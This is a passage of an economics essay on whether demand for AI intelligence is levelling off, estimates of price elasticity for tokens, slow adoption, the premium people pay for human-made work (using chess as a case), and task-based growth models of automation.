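In the same December 2025 interview, Altman said, "The main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ," but added that enterprises still wanted more. He expected consumers to value memory and warmth, and said many already wanted a bond with the chatbot. According to Kantrowitz, OpenAI's sales to businesses that build its models into their own software had grown faster than ChatGPT that year.

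OpenAI had recently run a rough test of the consumer half of this claim. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which makes them slower but improves their answers to hard questions. Before August 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of free users used one on a given day. OpenAI then introduced a router that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model, and Altman said the share had risen to 7 per cent. In December the company removed the router for free users and made the fast model the default again. Wired reported, citing an unnamed source, that the router had reduced daily use.

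The extra intelligence was free to those users, but they had to wait longer for answers, and many apparently thought it wasn't worth the wait. This supports Altman's view, at least for the questions people were already asking. Someone who wants a lentil recipe gets little from a deeper answer. The same person might wait all night for a correct diagnosis of a rare illness, but such questions are too uncommon to affect daily averages much.

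Businesses have responded more visibly to quality. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2. But a company that switches to a rival's better model may spend the same as before. A surge at one firm shows that buyers care which model is best, but total spending would also have to rise to show that they want more intelligence.

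Eric Glyman, one of the chief executives of Ramp, which issues business payment cards and tracks spending on them, thinks models are now capable enough for many buyers. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he suggests that a job needing an IQ of 120, as accounting might, gains enormously as models improve from 70 to 115 but very little as they go from 120 to 150. He also says Ramp would gladly let its coding agent take 10 per cent longer if that halved the price.

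If each task has its own threshold, demand for intelligence doesn't have one overall limit. A better model adds no value on tasks the old one could already do, but it makes new tasks possible. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that require a model scoring at least 100 and 10 that require a score of 150, and each of the harder tasks is worth fifty times as much as an easier one. Raising the model's score from 100 to 140 adds nothing, but a further rise to 150 makes the total value six times as large. A seller that saw no growth in sales after the first improvement could easily conclude, wrongly, that its customers had all the intelligence they wanted.

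### The levelling-off dispute

In his November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that AI firms' revenue from customers had plateaued far below the level that would justify their spending, but he gave no figures. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) also thought a slowdown was becoming more plausible, citing the investor Paul Kedrosky. Kedrosky's evidence, in *Chart of the Day* (2026), was that spending on tokens had flattened on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Glyman said the same month that the Jevons paradox, in which lower prices raise total spending, had stopped holding over the previous two months.

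OpenAI's figures fit this account. Its run rate was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. Anthropic's figures don't fit, since its run rate grew by about 10 billion dollars, or 14 per cent, in October alone.

If OpenAI's run rate stayed at 50 billion throughout October, the two companies' combined run rate rose 8 per cent that month, from about 121 billion to 131 billion. So Hanson's claim was wrong about the two biggest sellers combined, at least until the end of October. It may have been right about November, for which no comparable Anthropic figure is public. Forlini also notes that Google was taking market share, which could flatten OpenAI's sales even if the whole market was growing.

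OpenRouter's and Ramp's data each cover only part of the market. Kedrosky calls OpenRouter a useful slice of it because its customers are mostly developers eager to use the latest models. Large customers often buy through Amazon or Google instead, so a company could disappear from OpenRouter's figures because it had become a bigger buyer. Two months is also a very short time. Businesses set budgets once a year, and some that overspent in summer may just have been waiting for January.

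Growth has slowed over a longer period, though. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 6.9 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, from 4.7 billion to 11.6 billion, and by 5.4 billion in the third, to 17 billion. Growth therefore slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code was nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on weaker models, stronger rivals and perhaps the summer, and expected sales to recover after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

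So far, October's figures support Mowshowitz. Investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about 74 billion dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), but the run rate passed that two months early. One good month can exaggerate a run rate, and the filing included a warning that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

Hanson's claim about spending is better supported. Anthropic has committed to paying about 452 billion dollars, nearly all for computing, between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Spread evenly, this is about 106 billion a year, or 31 per cent more than its October run rate. OpenAI has commitments of around 750 billion by the end of the decade. Over four years that would be almost 190 billion a year, nearly four times its run rate. Both companies have bet that their sales will grow for years.

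### Estimating elasticity from the record

Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks the AI industry's future depends on whether the elasticity of demand for computing is above one, so that total spending rises as prices fall, or below one. He says it has been so close to one for decades that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, he thinks it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but have little effect on many others, in which case society would benefit greatly but investors would lose most of their money.

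When prices fall quickly, a small difference in elasticity can have a large effect on revenue. Kedrosky says token prices have been falling thirteenfold a year. At that rate, with nothing else changing, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise spending by 29 per cent a year, while 0.9 would lower it by 23 per cent. After five years, the seller's revenue would be 3.6 times its original level in the first case and about 28 per cent of it in the second.

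Kedrosky also says that the elasticity is falling closer to zero, which is hard to reconcile with his report of flat spending. If buyers spend the same amount after the price falls to a thirteenth, they are buying thirteen times as much, so the elasticity is one. If the elasticity were zero, they would buy no more than before and spending would fall by 92 per cent. His claim could still be true if something else, such as new customers, had kept spending up, but a chart of spending alone can't show that.

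Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports better figures, from Ramp's customers, who used 11.1 times as many tokens as before and spent 4.7 times as much. Those figures imply that the average price per token fell by 58 per cent, so the 43 per cent fall in prices he also reports must be calculated on a different basis. If the lower price caused all the extra use, the elasticity would be ln 11.1 ÷ ln (11.1 ÷ 4.7), or 2.8, and the answer to Quiggin's question would be very encouraging for the industry.

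It almost certainly didn't cause all of it. The models also improved, and many companies tried them for the first time. Let *G* be the factor by which token use would have grown if prices had stayed the same. Then

change in spending = *G* × (change in price)^(1−ε)

where both changes are ratios of new to old. The table shows how much the estimate depends on *G*.

| Growth in token use at unchanged prices (*G*) | Elasticity (ε) implied by Ramp's figures |
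|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 2.8 |
| 3 times | 1.5 |
| 4.7 times | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 0.4 |

Spending rose by a factor of 4.7. The elasticity is above one only if *G*, the factor by which better products and new users would have raised token use at unchanged prices, is less than 4.7. Nobody observed *G*, but token use grew very fast in 2026 because of agents, which can work for hours on a single request, so *G* could have been as high as 4.7.

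Most of Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have come from existing customers. Sacra (2026), a research firm, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue rose about twelvefold, so if the periods match, existing customers brought in roughly three quarters of the latest revenue. The number of customers paying at least 100,000 dollars a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, roughly in line with revenue, but many of them had previously been smaller customers. Existing customers' extra spending can't be attributed to price alone, because they also had better models and more employees using them.

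Agents' rereading also distorts estimates of demand based on token counts. According to *Industrialising Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026), agents account for about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, and more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens come from text they have already read. Sellers usually charge much less for repeated text. Suppose a customer buys 100 tokens at 1 cent each, then switches to an agent that uses 100 new tokens at the same price and rereads 600 old ones at a tenth of that price. Token use rises sevenfold, the average price falls by 77 per cent and spending rises from 100 cents to 160. These figures imply a price elasticity of 1.3, although the seller hasn't changed its prices.

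The average price also doesn't show how capable the models are that buyers are getting. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) distinguishes the price of a fixed level of ability, which falls sharply each year, from the cost of running the best models, which doesn't. Costs fall sharply for a company that keeps using last year's model but may not fall at all for one that always buys the best, and the two companies could have very different elasticities. This distinction also explains how Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, could see the Jevons paradox at work in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023 and that spending had doubled since late 2025. These changes are measured from different dates, so they can't be used together to calculate an elasticity.

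Anthropic's *Economic Index* instead compared tasks with one another. Among business customers, a task that cost 1 per cent more accounted for about 0.29 per cent less use, after allowing for some differences between tasks. Taken literally, that is an elasticity well below one. But tasks often cost more because they are long and important, such as repairing a large program, and if they became cheap, buyers would use AI for them more than this comparison implies.

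The elasticity estimate by Demirer and colleagues, just above one, is still more credible than any of these because it compares prices for the same model, but it measures the response over only a few days. Over a longer period, the response would include products that nobody could afford to make before. Altman told Axios about a man who used GPT-5.6 to write software for a niche in a small industry and sold it to 50 people for about 500 dollars a month each. That is about 300,000 dollars a year, too little to cover the millions that Altman says programmers would have cost. If such cases are common, the long-run elasticity could be well above one. Axios doubts that they are, since most people don't have business ideas that lack only a programmer.

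Quiggin is right that an elasticity below one would be dangerous for sellers, but their revenue could still grow if the models kept improving. In the last row of the table, the elasticity is only 0.4, yet spending rises 4.7-fold because customers want much more of the improved product at any given price. If the models stopped improving, whether spending rose as prices fell would depend on elasticity alone.

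### Capability, use and slow adoption

Tests of what models can do often suggest that businesses should be buying far more. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared the models' work with that of experienced professionals without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 per cent of the time. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83 per cent for GPT-5.4.

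The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games, that took people an average of 29 hours. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Models have improved much since then, so this figure applies only to what clients could buy in 2025.

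The two results are compatible because GDPval gave the model one well-defined task at a time with the relevant files attached, while a freelance project has many parts and one bad part can ruin it. If a project had five tasks and the model had an independent 47.6 per cent chance of doing each one well, it would do all five well only 2.4 per cent of the time. A client who didn't hire an agent to animate an advertisement in 2025 may have wanted cheap animation very much, but nobody was selling an agent that could do it reliably.

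In *The State of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above 1 billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise. Even where the models work, these results could reflect weak demand, if companies found little worth doing with the agents, or slow adoption, if they paid for them before learning how to use them.

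The evidence on programming is more detailed because researchers can track the work from writing code to its use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Where the effect on activity was largest, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as they did without the tools.

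The gap between coding and releases looks mostly like slow adoption. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of a programmer who uses AI to make a shared software library three times faster. Colleagues must still understand, check and trust the new code, and they may reject it even if it is better. Their caution has drawbacks, but it isn't evidence of whether users want faster software. Better tools for checking code would narrow the gap, and so would letting agents release code themselves, though that could be dangerous.

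Slow checking can't explain why people didn't download the programs that did come out. The simplest explanation is that they already had enough software and too little time to try more, which would mean that demand was weak. But new programs can take years to find users. Download counts would also miss programs that people write for themselves and tools like the one that Altman's acquaintance sold to 50 customers. The result is a good reason not to assume that more output means more value, but downloads can't measure how much value the new software has.

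Hanson also argues that the effects are weak because programmers' total wages haven't risen noticeably, as he would expect if AI had made programmers much more productive. That follows only if customers respond to cheaper software by buying much more of it, and the extra money goes to programmers rather than AI companies. Another reader replied that most employers hadn't yet been through one annual round of hiring and pay reviews since coding agents became good. That is a fair reply in 2026, but it will be a poor one in 2029, when most employers will have been through several.

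Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't drive half of the country's factory machinery until about 1920. Owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. A survey in 1900 would have found low use and modest savings, which a reader could have mistaken for a lack of interest in electric power.

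Ramp's data suggest that most companies are still at an early stage. The top 1 per cent of spenders account for 80 per cent of spending on tokens, so on average each spends about 400 times as much as each of the other companies. Some of this gap reflects size, and some businesses, such as bakeries, may never need many tokens. If slow adoption is the main reason, the other companies should spend more as they learn from the heavy users, even without better models. If they already use AI for everything they want, they will spend more only when a better model or a new use appears. Glyman's two months of data can't distinguish these cases, but following the same companies for two or three years could.

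## Chess after the engines: wants that a machine cannot meet

Chess is a good example of people continuing to pay for human work after a machine has become better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and a free program on a phone now plays far better than any human, but people still pay to watch, play and learn from one another.

Chess.com, the largest chess site, says it grew from 100 million members at the end of 2022 to 250 million in early 2026 (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026). Many of those accounts are probably dormant, but Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year* reports 12.5 billion games on the site in a single year. People watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the live-streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, according to Front Office Sports. Nobody has comparable figures for 1997,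 when few people were online. The often-repeated total of 605 million players worldwide comes from 2012 polling, so it can't show a trend either.

Prize money at the top hasn't kept up with the audience. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for 3 million dollars in 1990, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for 2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. The Esports World Cup, a newer event, has a chess prize pool of 1.5 million dollars, according to *Chess Cements Its Status as an Esports Giant*, and Magnus Carlsen won 250,000 there in 2025. But Sherwood News notes that many of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters lead fairly unglamorous lives and prizes often only supplement their income.

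Most of the growth came more than twenty years after Deep Blue and had little to do with it. The main causes were the pandemic and a television series about a fictional chess prodigy. In November 2020, the month after the series appeared, Chess.com added 2.8 million users, according to Front Office Sports' *Queen's Reign Continues*. Scroll.in's *How the Covid-19 pandemic, a TV show and a cat bot boosted* lists other causes: a cheating scandal, a photograph of two famous footballers at a chessboard, and a cat-themed computer opponent that Chess.com launched in January 2023. Playing against the computer is one of the most popular activities on the site, so some of this demand is for machine opponents.

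Chess lessons are also a poor test. Engines find better moves than human teachers do, but for most of this period they couldn't explain those moves. A pupil who hired a teacher may simply have been buying the better explanation.

The response to cheating is clearer evidence that chess audiences want to know a person found the moves. A player who secretly takes moves from an engine plays better chess, but organisers search players for hidden devices and ban the ones they catch. When Carlsen accused the American grandmaster Hans Niemann of cheating in 2022, newspapers that rarely mention chess covered the dispute for weeks. Niemann denied it, and investigators for the international federation found no statistical evidence that he had cheated over the board.

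A single chess player can have several quite different wants, and a general superintelligence could meet only some of them.

| What would satisfy the want | Example from chess | Could a general superintelligence meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A result, whoever produces it | The best move in a difficult position | Yes, and engines already do |
| A human origin or relationship | A weekly game with an old friend | No, though it could free the friend's evenings |
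| Rank over others | Being world champion | For one person at a time, at the others' expense |
| A naturally scarce thing | The board Fischer and Spassky used in 1972 | Only with a substitute |
| Something nobody wants yet | Before 2023, a cat to lose to | It depends what people come to want |

### Paying for a human maker

Many experiments show people the same work labeled as made by a human or by a machine. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews a large number of them and reports that people rate paintings, music and news headlines lower when they think a machine made them. The usual explanations are that people value the maker's effort and a connection with the maker, and that they attribute more experience and agency to a human mind.

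Researchers at Columbia ran six experiments with 2,965 people between 2017 and 2023. Participants generally couldn't tell human from AI art, yet they valued works labelled as AI-made 62 per cent lower, according to Columbia Business School's *When Machines Mimic, Don't Create*. In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

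What people say they would pay can differ from what they do pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and asked how much of their payment, or how much extra work, they would give up to read the rest. People who thought AI had written the story judged it more harshly but offered just as much money and work to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for an AI story.

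The most thorough test so far, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 296 amateurs and 180 people from creative industries improve simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI wrote a single instruction to the same agent without human help. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain original, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate the amount. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later study with 549 new buyers, the professionals' games also did worse than the AI's.

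Telling buyers who had designed each game barely changed how much more they paid for the AI's games, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers also couldn't identify the designer on their own. They gave the AI's games a 59.3 per cent chance of being human-designed and the human games 58.2 per cent.

This is good evidence against a strong preference for human designers of cheap entertainment. But the human designers contributed little. For each game, an amateur typed about 60 words of instructions and a machine wrote the code, so telling buyers that a person had designed it meant only that a stranger had sent a few messages. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to markets with stars, such as music, and think buyers might care more about a maker they knew.

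Image sales support the same conclusion as the games. Goldberg and Lam studied an online marketplace that labeled AI-made images. After these images arrived, sales rose but human creators fared worse, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Origin may matter more for things people keep and show to others. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one, apparently because bidders assumed that a machine could always produce another. Imas gives no sample size. He has since become director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026). Sellers could narrow the gap by proving that no more copies will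 be made, as photographers do with numbered editions. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes planned real-money auctions of labelled prints and haiku mugs, whose results should give better evidence.

The main studies of advice and care measure people's ratings and choices, not what they pay. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or both. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that sympathetic messages written by AI comforted people more when they believed a human had written them. People who wanted emotional support also tended to choose a human. However, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person,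 at least in the short run.

### Counterfeits and changing tastes

If people can't tell whether a human made something, a false label may satisfy them. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes an experiment in which researchers showed museum visitors AI-generated paintings of miners and disaster survivors. They told half the visitors that the paintings were by Jamie Kendricks, an invented artist, and those visitors felt more empathy for the people in the pictures.

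The fake label gave the visitors the feeling they wanted, but most of them would surely object if they found out. Someone who wants a letter from a friend doesn't get one if a machine writes it, even if she never finds out. A superintelligence could therefore satisfy many people who want human work without giving them what they want. Certificates help honest sellers, and the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, now offers a label for human-written books. Live events are easier to verify, which may be one reason chess has survived so well.

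Tastes can also change. In 1930 the American musicians' union advertised heavily against "canned music" in cinemas and urged audiences to demand live orchestras. Audiences soon got used to recorded sound, and the orchestras disappeared. Children who grow up with machine tutors and companions may care less about human ones than their parents do. But engines have been better than people at chess for nearly thirty years, and fans still care who is playing, perhaps because much of the appeal is the contest between two people.

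Human company isn't necessarily in short supply. If everyone spent three hours a day giving someone else their full attention, everyone could receive three hours of it. Machines that took over paperwork and cleaning would make this easier. But a famous person's attention is scarce. Giving each Chess.com member one minute would take Carlsen about 476 years without sleep.

### Rank, from Keynes to the T-shirt auction

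In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying those needs lifts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that rich countries could satisfy absolute needs within a hundred years, after which people might work 15 hours a week. He expected living standards to rise between fourfold and eightfold by 2030. The rise in output per person in Britain and the United States is already within that range, yet full-time workers in Britain still average around 37 hours a week.

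Competition for rank may be part of the reason. But people also spend their higher incomes on air travel and hip replacements, which most would want even if nobody else had them. Many people also have no income except their wages, so they can't choose a 15-hour week.

The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". He argued that growth can give everyone a washing machine, but not a senior job or a cottage in empty countryside. As people get richer, they bid up the price of these scarce things. Some of their effort to get ahead also cancels out, because when most applicants have a degree, employers ask for a better one.

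In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested whether people want something more because others can't have it. They offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four to eight. In some groups, the experimenter rolled a die to pick one to three people who could not buy one. The others could each still get an identical shirt, but their median offer was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy.

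In an auction of a single shirt, with 274 people, randomly barring some of them from bidding raised the average bid by about 78 cents, even though the remaining bidders faced less competition. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least had much less effect. This fits the explanation that buyers enjoy owning what others want and can't get. The sums are small and the participants came from a university pool, so the experiments are weak evidence of what share of their budgets households spend for this reason. Making more shirts could not meet this part of the demand, because the buyers were paying for other people to go without.

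A superintelligence can't make everyone the winner of a contest, but people may pay a great deal for its help in winning one. Every leading chess player prepares with engines, because a player who refused would lose, and there is still only one world champion. Suppose two companies are fighting over $10 million in court and each spends $1 million on an artificial lawyer. If the lawyers are equally good, the odds stay the same and the seller of the lawyers collects $2 million. Nobody else gains unless the verdict is fairer. Sales for litigation, marketing and war can therefore overstate a machine's value to the public.

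People can partly ease the shortage of top places by creating more competitions. Chess has champions by age, country and speed of play, and a machine could devise many new games. But a title is worth little to its holder if nobody else cares about it, and the number of people who might care is limited.

### Particular places and wants that don't exist yet

Whether a substitute for a naturally scarce thing will do depends on how specific the want is. Someone who wants a warm beach will accept a good substitute, such as the kilometres of seafront Dubai has built from dredged sand, but someone who wants the beach where her parents met won't. Better technology can make scarce places easier to reach, but as Hirsch pointed out, the crowds may spoil what the visitors came for. Land and original paintings would probably become more expensive as people got richer, since nobody can make more of the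 exact thing.

Claims about what people will want later are harder to assess. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who wrongly predicts that people will eventually spend nearly all their income on songs. This economist reasons that people will get ever better at producing horses, cheese and yurts but will want only so many of them, while a song will always need a singer. Songs still take a tiny share of spending today, because people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no quantity of horses could replace. Trammell also cites the original Coca-Cola, which fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept inventing alternatives.

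So far, new inventions have kept creating new wants, which is evidence against the idea that wants run out. This also supports the enthusiasts' case, since a superintelligence should be very good at inventing. But some of these new wants are for things done by a person. In 1997 hardly anyone wanted to watch a stranger play one-minute chess in her bedroom while talking to her audience, and now millions do.

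The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create the wants they satisfy, satisfying them may not make anyone better off. Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn almost all their wants from others, including the want for literature, and that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. Hayek is right about novels, but a superintelligence that could shape tastes as easily as it made products could meet every new want by encouraging only those that were easy to meet. Its success in meeting wants would then be weak evidence of its value.

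### Bostrom on a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if technology could do everything. In the milder case, which he calls shallow redundancy, people would lose paid work but could still garden, exercise and raise children. Under deep redundancy, such activities would also lose their practical purpose. A pill could keep people fit, a machine would choose their purchases better than they could, and a robot might even take better care of their children.

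Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, under the rules, so carrying it there wouldn't satisfy her. A machine can build the course and coach her, but it can't play her round for her. Other people can also give someone a purpose, for instance by wanting a friend rather than a robot to speak at their wedding.

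The computer-game experiment offers a little evidence on how producers react to redundancy. About 81 per cent of them were at least moderately proud of their games, and 71.5 per cent were willing to pay for a personal link to one. After watching an AI design a game on its own, they made better games but took slightly less pride in them, by 0.14 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant change in how much they enjoyed the work. Chess players seem to have reacted similarly to engines, since they still play even though they know a phone could beat them.

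Bostrom also considers technology that could change the brain directly. A person who felt useless could use it to remove the feeling. Whether that satisfies the want or only removes it is a philosophical question, but either way it would reduce demand for anything else that might have satisfied it.

### Small wants and large shares of spending

A want that machines can't meet may take up most spending even if it contributes little to wellbeing. Trammell illustrates this with the formula

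u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where u is a person's wellbeing, K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L is the quantity of human work she buys for its own sake. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of wellbeing and human work at most 1. Both run into diminishing marginal utility, but machines can multiply K without limit while the number of people stays fixed. If prices follow marginal utility and L stays at 1, the shares are:

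| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of wellbeing from machine-made goods | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 94% | 52% |
| 10 | 94% | 99% |

In the last row, machine-made goods provide nearly all the wellbeing but account for about 1 per cent of spending, because they have become very cheap. Almost all spending goes on concerts and conversation.

Imas expects a less extreme outcome, with a growing share of spending in rich countries going to what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of the value. He points out that people with high incomes already spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education. He thinks the desire for exclusive things will be slow to run out because people compare themselves with others. He cites Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more, then reversed course. Starbucks also brought back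 ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the baristas.

Trammell doubts that his formula describes the future, mainly because new goods would keep raising the upper limit of what machines can offer. People's time is also limited, so they may turn down a human performer, even when the ticket is free, if they could spend the hour on something far better. This argument is persuasive for a mediocre concert but less so for friendship, because friends can enjoy machine-made things together, and a better film may improve their evening.

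In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages without spending a noticeable share of their income on performers. The spending of today's rich is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because there will be new things to buy by then. But performers are only a small part of the relational sector as Imas defines it, which also includes education, care and hospitality. Together these services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

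### Counting "nearly all"

Counting wants can't establish what proportion of them a superintelligence could meet, because wants don't come in units. Dinner with a friend could count as one want or five, and a machine could meet four of the five by growing, cooking, serving and clearing away the food, but it couldn't supply the friend's company. Households want most of what they buy for the result, regardless of who or what produces it, so it is fair to say that a superintelligence could provide nearly everything on a list of their purchases.

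Even current figures give a wide range for the demand for work that people want a human to do. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1 per cent of US output, Trammell notes, and wages there less than 0.6 per cent. Imas's 50 million workers are about 30 per cent of everyone employed in the country. But a hospital pays a nurse partly to notice that a patient is getting worse and partly to sit with him, and nobody has worked out how much of the pay is for each. As long as no machine can do the nurse's job, we can't tell from her wage how much patients would pay for a human nurse. If wages in care and teaching held up after machines could match the results, that would be strong evidence for Imas's argument.

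The claim is hardest to defend on importance. Food, shelter and medicine are results, and anyone who lacks them needs them urgently. But people need companionship too. A 2010 analysis of 148 studies by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50 per cent higher odds of surviving the period studied. Part of the link may run the other way, since healthy people also find it easier to keep friends.

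Most people have friends and family without paying for them, so a machine that can't supply them could still be worth as much as Good or Russell thought. Its builders would be wrong to promise nearly everything that matters to people, but they could more safely promise nearly everything that people now buy for its results.

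## Growth and wages when machines can do almost every task, and when they can do every task

Suppose people spend half their money on phones, which machines make, and half on nursing, which people do. Machines then make nine times as many phones, while the amount of nursing stays the same. How much better off people are depends on how readily they accept phones in place of nursing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If phones become one per cent cheaper relative to nursing, the ratio of phones to nursing that people buy rises by σ per cent.

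The standard formula for combining two goods, or two tasks, is

Y = [a × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + b × X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the two quantities as multiples of what they were at the start, and a and b are their shares of spending at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (a/X₁ + b/X₂)

Suppose phones start at half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between phones and other goods is one half. If the number of phones rises ninefold and the quantity of other goods stays the same, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5/9 + 0.5), or 1.8, times its starting level. Even unlimited phones would only double the starting output. With the ninefold increase, phones also fall from half of spending to a tenth, because their relative price falls by a larger factor than their quantity rises. With an elasticity of one, the same increase would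 triple output, and phones would keep their half of spending. With an elasticity above one, unlimited phones would mean unlimited output.

In 1967, William Baumol described how, when the elasticity is low, a growing share of spending goes to the industries that improve slowly. Nurses' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or too few people will become nurses, so nursing gets more expensive even though nurses work as well as they ever did. Economists call this the cost disease. Farmers in rich countries, by contrast, produce far more food than they once did but receive a much smaller share of national income.

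### A few tasks left for people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combine the cost disease with automation. They treat the economy as a list of tasks. Capital, which includes machines and software, does the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one, so every task is essential.

Automating more tasks then raises capital's share of income, while adding more capital lowers it. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and there are three units of capital for every worker, each able to do as much as a worker. If machines do half of the tasks, capital earns 25 per cent of income. If machines do two thirds of the tasks, it earns 57 per cent. If the amount of capital then quadruples, machine work becomes so cheap that capital's share falls back to 25 per cent, although output is more than twice what it was at the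 start.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few things they do are scarce and essential.

Aghion and his co-authors also consider a superintelligence with unlimited ability at mental tasks. If physical tasks are essential and don't improve, its direct effect on output may be modest. Output takes off only if the superintelligence also finds ways to make physical work far more productive. Physical laws can limit such gains, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a power station. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

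Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens when some tasks become free and unlimited:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of initial spending that went on those tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, which leaves 1 ÷ (1 − s). This matches the phone formula, because a/X₁ disappears when X₁ is unlimited. It is also Amdahl's law, with spending in place of time.

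| Share of initial spending that becomes free | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the middle column, raising the share of tasks automated from 95 to 99 per cent adds 80 times the original output, about four times as much as all the earlier automation. The value of automating the other tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the last few are automated too. This is a good argument for generality, because a machine that does 95 per cent of tasks perfectly and can't do the others is worth much less than one that does nearly all of them.

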